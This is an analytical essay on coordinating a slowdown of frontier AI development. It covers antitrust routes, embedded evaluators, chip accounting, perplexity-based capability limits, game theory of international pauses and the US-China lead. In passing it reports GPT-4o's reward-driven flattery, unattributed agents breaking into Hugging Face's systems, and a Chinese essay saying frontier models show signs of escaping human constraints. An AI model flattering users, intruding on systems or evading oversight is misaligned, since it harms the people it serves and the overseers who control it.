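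The Chamber is the largest business lobby in the United States, and it chose the experts and the question. It gave them two positions to react to, one against an exemption and one for an exemption or guidance. Neither included regulating the developers directly, but one expert recommended it anyway, arguing that the companies had shown they lacked the incentive to prevent serious risks themselves. The survey is good evidence that few of these specialists want an exemption, but weaker evidence of how they would compare guidance with regulation.

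Companies could also work through a standards body, as another of the experts suggested. Under a 2004 federal law, a standards body that notifies the authorities can have its work judged under the rule of reason, and pays only actual damages if it is found liable. But the law does not give the companies that take part the same protection. Writing a test together is fairly safe for them, but also promising each other not to release a model until a certain date is much riskier.

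Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies can already lawfully do more joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. He is a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, a firm that advises businesses, so he has a commercial interest in finding lawful options for them. His argument is sound for research, testing and warnings about faults, but less convincing for an agreement to hold back a finished product.

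Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, are more hostile to the companies and call their request for an exemption "a ruse". They propose a structure for safety talks as a stopgap until Washington has what they consider real leadership. Their article appeared in the Washington Monthly, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power and has a regular section on monopolies, so the magazine has a prior commitment to strong antitrust law, just as the Chamber has one to business. Yet the Chamber's experts and the magazine's writers both oppose a special exemption, so that view is harder to dismiss as the position of one political camp.

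Of these remedies, only a statutory exemption would protect an actual agreement to slow down from both the government and private plaintiffs. The Defense Production Act already gives similar protection to agreements that the president sponsors in the interests of national defence. In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. But Congress wrote the law mainly to increase supplies, so using it to hold back AI would go well beyond its main purpose.

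A new exemption could be much narrower. It might cover only delays that an independent body had approved after a failed safety test, require the companies to publish their agreement, forbid them to discuss prices, and expire after two years. These terms would address part of Hawley's objection, though the companies would still choose when to ask for a delay.

Direct regulation would avoid the problem. If the law required every frontier developer to wait 60 days before using a new model to build its successor, each company could comply without any agreement between them. The companies can also lobby for such a law together, because the courts have long protected joint requests to the government, even when the result would restrict competition. In June, Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, and Amodei warned that existing measures were at least a year behind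 AI's progress.

Congress would have to pass either regulation or a statutory exemption, so it could set the waiting period itself instead of letting the companies negotiate one. An exemption would let the companies change an agreement within days of discovering a new danger, but Congress could give a regulator the same power. Both options face similar political opposition. In September, Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and rejected calls for regulation, and most Republicans in Congress sided with him.

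## Could a slowdown be checked, and would others undo it?

Whether Congress or the companies set a waiting period, someone has to check that developers observe it. Even if they do, developers in other countries may keep going and overtake them.

### What outsiders can see

A promise about rollout speed would be fairly easy to check, because release dates are public and anyone with an account can test a public model. If a developer promises to keep a new model at 1% of users for a week, an inspector with 300 ordinary accounts should find it on about three of them. If 30 accounts have it, the developer has almost certainly broken its promise. The inspector needs to be able to tell the two versions apart and to keep the developer from recognising the accounts.

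Internal use and training are much harder to see than public releases. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos for months before the public could. Outsiders can watch a company build data centres and buy chips, but the company can use the same chips to train a new model or to serve customers. Checking a promise to develop AI more slowly therefore requires people inside the company or reliable records of what its computers are doing. Outsiders could more easily check a promise to slow public releases, but no current proposal asks developers to make one.

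### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to pacing. Under his plan, they get offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

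| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto reports | They publish independently |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

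Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's November assessment had found most informative about the acceleration of Anthropic's research, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers could therefore see METR's conclusion but could not check it. Anthropic could not stop METR from disagreeing with it, though, and METR said publicly that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

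Redactions matter less when a rule is simple. An evaluator can report that a company waited 14 days before using a new model, or that it didn't, and reveal no trade secrets. But whether the company's safeguards are "adequate" is a judgement, and readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the person who made that judgement.

Karpf doubts that such evaluators can be independent. Supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, whereas an AI company invites its evaluators in. He also expects pay to undermine their independence. He often sees Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he thinks an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, he says, the money will probably come from people who have invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement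 to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron before Enron collapsed.

METR's public criticism is some evidence against this, and Amodei wants a law requiring evaluators. But until there is one, Karpf is right that a company can end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

Six people also can't examine everything. If they inspect a random 5% of a company's training jobs, and the company has spread forbidden work over 20 jobs, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one. If the company has put all the forbidden work into a single job, the chance is only 5%. But a job that large would use a lot of chips, so records of chip use could reveal it even if the evaluators didn't inspect it.

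### Accounting for the chips

EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) points out that AI, unlike most software, depends on scarce chips and huge data centres, which governments can monitor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) bases a six-layer verification system on this. A company or country first declares its large clusters of AI chips. Inspectors then try to confirm that permitted work accounts for all the large-scale computing done on them. If it does, no computing power is left over for a forbidden training run.

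For example, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm that 45 million went to customers, 15 million to permitted research and 8 million to safety work, 4 million remain unexplained. If the same amount went unexplained every month, a developer would need ten months to hide a forbidden training run of 40 million chip-hours.

Chip accounting fails if the company has a data centre it didn't declare, or disguises forbidden training as other work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore separates finding the chips from checking that nobody is using known chips for a large training run. It adds a third task, confirming that reported test results are authentic. Chip accounting also can't detect when a researcher thinks of a better training method, which may need only small experiments.

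### A limit based on perplexity

A limit on capability needs a measure of it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The measurement comes after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities of p1, p2 and so on up to pn, then:

perplexity = 1 / (p1 × p2 × … × pn)^(1/n)

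A model that gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 50%, 20% and 50% has a perplexity of 2.71, which means it was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.71 equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave them 80%, 25% and 50% has a perplexity of 2.15.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, which is 1.00 for the first of these models and 0.77 for the second. Those are close to its real figures on its own unpublished code, where GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when their loss reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

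How long such a limit would hold developers back depends on how fast the loss is falling. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. If the limits were 0.05 apart, OpenAI would once have taken more than two years to get from one to the next. It would now take less than four months, so each limit would slow OpenAI down only if the next monitoring milestone took longer than that to reach.

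Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan offered to work on shared measures but raised several objections, mainly that the loss misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a third model, o3, has a similar loss and scores 149.

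*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

Kaplan also fears that limiting pretraining would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. This objection is serious because badly chosen rewards caused both GPT-4o's flattery and the goblins.

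Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among 19 open-weight models, scores on a capability index rose by 6.9 points a year at the same perplexity, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. A limit would slow progress to about half its speed, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to closed models, or to developers who respond to a limit by putting all their effort into reinforcement learning.

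The measure is also easy to cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, although it may be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would need to read the training code and data and try to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

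Kaplan's remaining objection is that OpenAI and Anthropic can't compare their scores, because each tests on its own private code. This problem looks easier to solve. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could readily build a common test. Ivanov corrected for differences in how models divide text into tokens, and got much the same result from web pages, code and other material.

Larsen and colleagues would welcome a limit, despite its faults, if an outside body judged compliance. They worry more that researchers would keep discovering better training methods, which a company could use all at once if it broke the agreement, or which someone could steal. They would prefer to limit research on those methods too, but a discovery is much harder to inspect than a training run.

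### Why a long pause needs stricter checks

Checking another country is harder than checking a company, because a country can keep inspectors out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of which is six months ahead. Both stop improving their models and continue safety research, but either could secretly break the pause.

A follower that cheats needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first, it gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, but it has less left to learn from them as it catches up. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that waits a year before cheating can catch up in 8.6 months.

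In the paper's example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't find out in time, and 1 if it does, because the race resumes. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 is about 2.5. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance that high.

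| Time since the pause began | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Slowest average discovery time that still deters it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 months | 12 months | 31 months |
| 12 months | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18.9 months | 6.9 months | 18 months |
| 24 months | 5.7 months | 15 months |

Inspections that find violations sooner cost more. In the example, the countries gain enough from cooperating to pay for inspections that take 18 months on average to find a violation, but not for faster ones, so they can sustain the agreement for 18.9 months. The agreement can last 31.8 months if inspections cost half as much, but it can't begin if they cost twice as much. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause between the United States and China, which would be far too long to sustain under any of these assumptions.

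Gan chose the values of the outcomes for illustration and says that no evidence guides some of them, so the months shouldn't be taken literally. In his scenario, a follower that cheats and overtakes the frozen leader still doesn't reach the most advanced AI first, so cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. If the chance of discovery is 32%, cheating has a 68% chance of succeeding, and few governments would accept that risk in a matter of national security.

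The general pattern is more convincing than the numbers. Inspections that are good enough when a pause begins may not be two years later, unless the agreement also limits the growth of computing power.

### How long is the American lead?

According to Amodei, the democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China. Estimates of that lead differ, partly because people measure different things.

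| Source | Estimated lead |
| --- | --- |
| Amodei | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| AI Futures Project, as used by Gan | 4 to 8 months |
| Forum post on slowdowns | 3 to 6 months |

If American companies have a six-month lead and Chinese developers continue at full speed, the American companies can delay their progress by a total of six months before they lose the lead. They could stop completely for six months or work at half speed for a year. The 60-day waiting period in Amodei's outline of a law might delay superintelligence by 126 days, which would use up about two-thirds of a six-month lead or all of a four-month one.

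This arithmetic may be too pessimistic because it assumes that Chinese developers would progress just as quickly without new American work to learn from. In Gan's model, a six-month lead allows a 12-month stop.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the US lead over China in research matters less than its lead in computing power, which is about nine to one. A leading American company has roughly 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, and could do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. It could then match the Chinese company's speed with less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety work and customers. Anthropic also describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial. According to The Decoder, an analysis Anthropic cites expects the chips Huawei makes to provide only 4%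 as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026.

Yet Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier. Anthropic attributes this partly to smuggled chips and to Chinese companies' use of American computing power through data centres abroad. Parrack adds that China could close much of the gap overnight by stealing a model's weights, and recommends using a slowdown to improve security. Unless American companies do so, their lead isn't a reliable measure of how long they can wait before Chinese developers catch up.

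Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what it means to lead in AI, and on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. A few months' advantage on a test may do little for a country's army or factories. This is a fair criticism of treating the loss of a small lead as a disaster. If it is right, the democracies can safely slow down by more than Amodei thinks.

Open-weight models limit a slowdown in another way. The best ones are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. In July 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, topped an American coding leaderboard, though that doesn't show it was the best model overall. On the index Ivanov used, the frontier has been advancing by 16.6 points a year and the best open-weight models by 13.3. At those rates, open-weight models would fall another 2.4 months behind each year, but the two trends may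 not cover the same period.

### Would a slower rollout use up the lead?

A company that releases a finished model to its customers over two weeks can continue its research in the meantime, so it loses none of its lead in development. It may lose some sales, but a competitor four months behind has nothing better to offer the waiting customers than what they already use.

A slower rollout may even protect the developer's lead, because competitors can train their own models on a released model's answers, a method called distillation. Gan finds that a follower takes longer to catch up when it learns less from the leader. However, a competitor needs only a few accounts, so releasing the model to a random 1% of users would hardly prevent distillation, and the developer would have to screen its first customers instead.

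Parrack argues for slowing research while continuing to deploy AI, because nine times the computing power lets the United States run roughly nine times as many AI workers. The country would give up much of that advantage if companies withheld their models for as long as a year. Larsen and colleagues add that unused abilities build up when deployment is delayed.

How long a delay is useful also depends on how far the best open-weight models lag behind. Suppose a developer holds back a model for eight months because criminals might misuse it, and an equally capable open-weight model appears after six. The last two months protect hardly anyone, because anybody can download the open-weight model and try to remove its safeguards. The first six months are still useful if defenders spend them fixing the systems that criminals would attack.

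### What China has said

China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026). The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

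The two texts make it harder to argue that China's leaders don't recognise the danger, though neither contains a promise to slow down. A country that fears losing control of its own AI has a reason to want limits even if it distrusts the United States.

According to ABC News, Amodei thinks the United States could seek three kinds of agreement with China and other authoritarian governments. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

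In September, during a state visit, the White House announced measures to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the measures in a footnote to his second essay. A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, though it can't verify that anyone has slowed down. In July, Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had broken into its systems. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, officials might have taken the attack for an act of the American government.

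Amodei also wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. The restrictions could make an agreement harder to reach, since China would be negotiating with a country that was trying to hold it back. But by limiting China's computing power, they might make an agreement easier to verify. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

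### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks accused the companies of seeking rules that suit them, and an opinion article in The Daily Wire made a similar charge about Anthropic's policy paper on China. The article argued that the company exaggerates a real threat to justify regulations that only it could easily handle. EconoTimes adds that limits on chip exports could keep Chinese competitors from catching up.

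Such motives are plausible, but the law Amodei outlines would be an odd way to hold back smaller competitors. It would spare companies far from the frontier, and its waiting period would most hurt whichever company had the newest model, often Anthropic.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also each delayed some training since Sacks dared them to slow down without the government. The delays were short, but the companies would not have needed to make them if they wanted only regulation.

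A related objection is that if a few large companies write rules for everyone else, they will tend to choose tests their own models pass and safeguards they already have, even if they mean well. An outside body could write the tests instead, as Larsen and colleagues want for perplexity, but much of the necessary knowledge is inside the companies. The body would therefore have to hire some former company staff or rely on embedded evaluators, and both options bring back Karpf's worry about independence.

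A coordinated slowdown may also be politically unrealistic for now. EconoTimes reports that Trump has rejected one for fear of losing ground to China, and ABC News reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also opposes the idea. If Meta kept going at full speed, other companies would have less reason to hold back. These political obstacles are a strong objection to any plan that needs a treaty or a new federal law soon. They are a weaker objection to embedded evaluators, which two companies have already accepted without a law, and hardly an objection to slower rollouts, which a company can begin with its next release.
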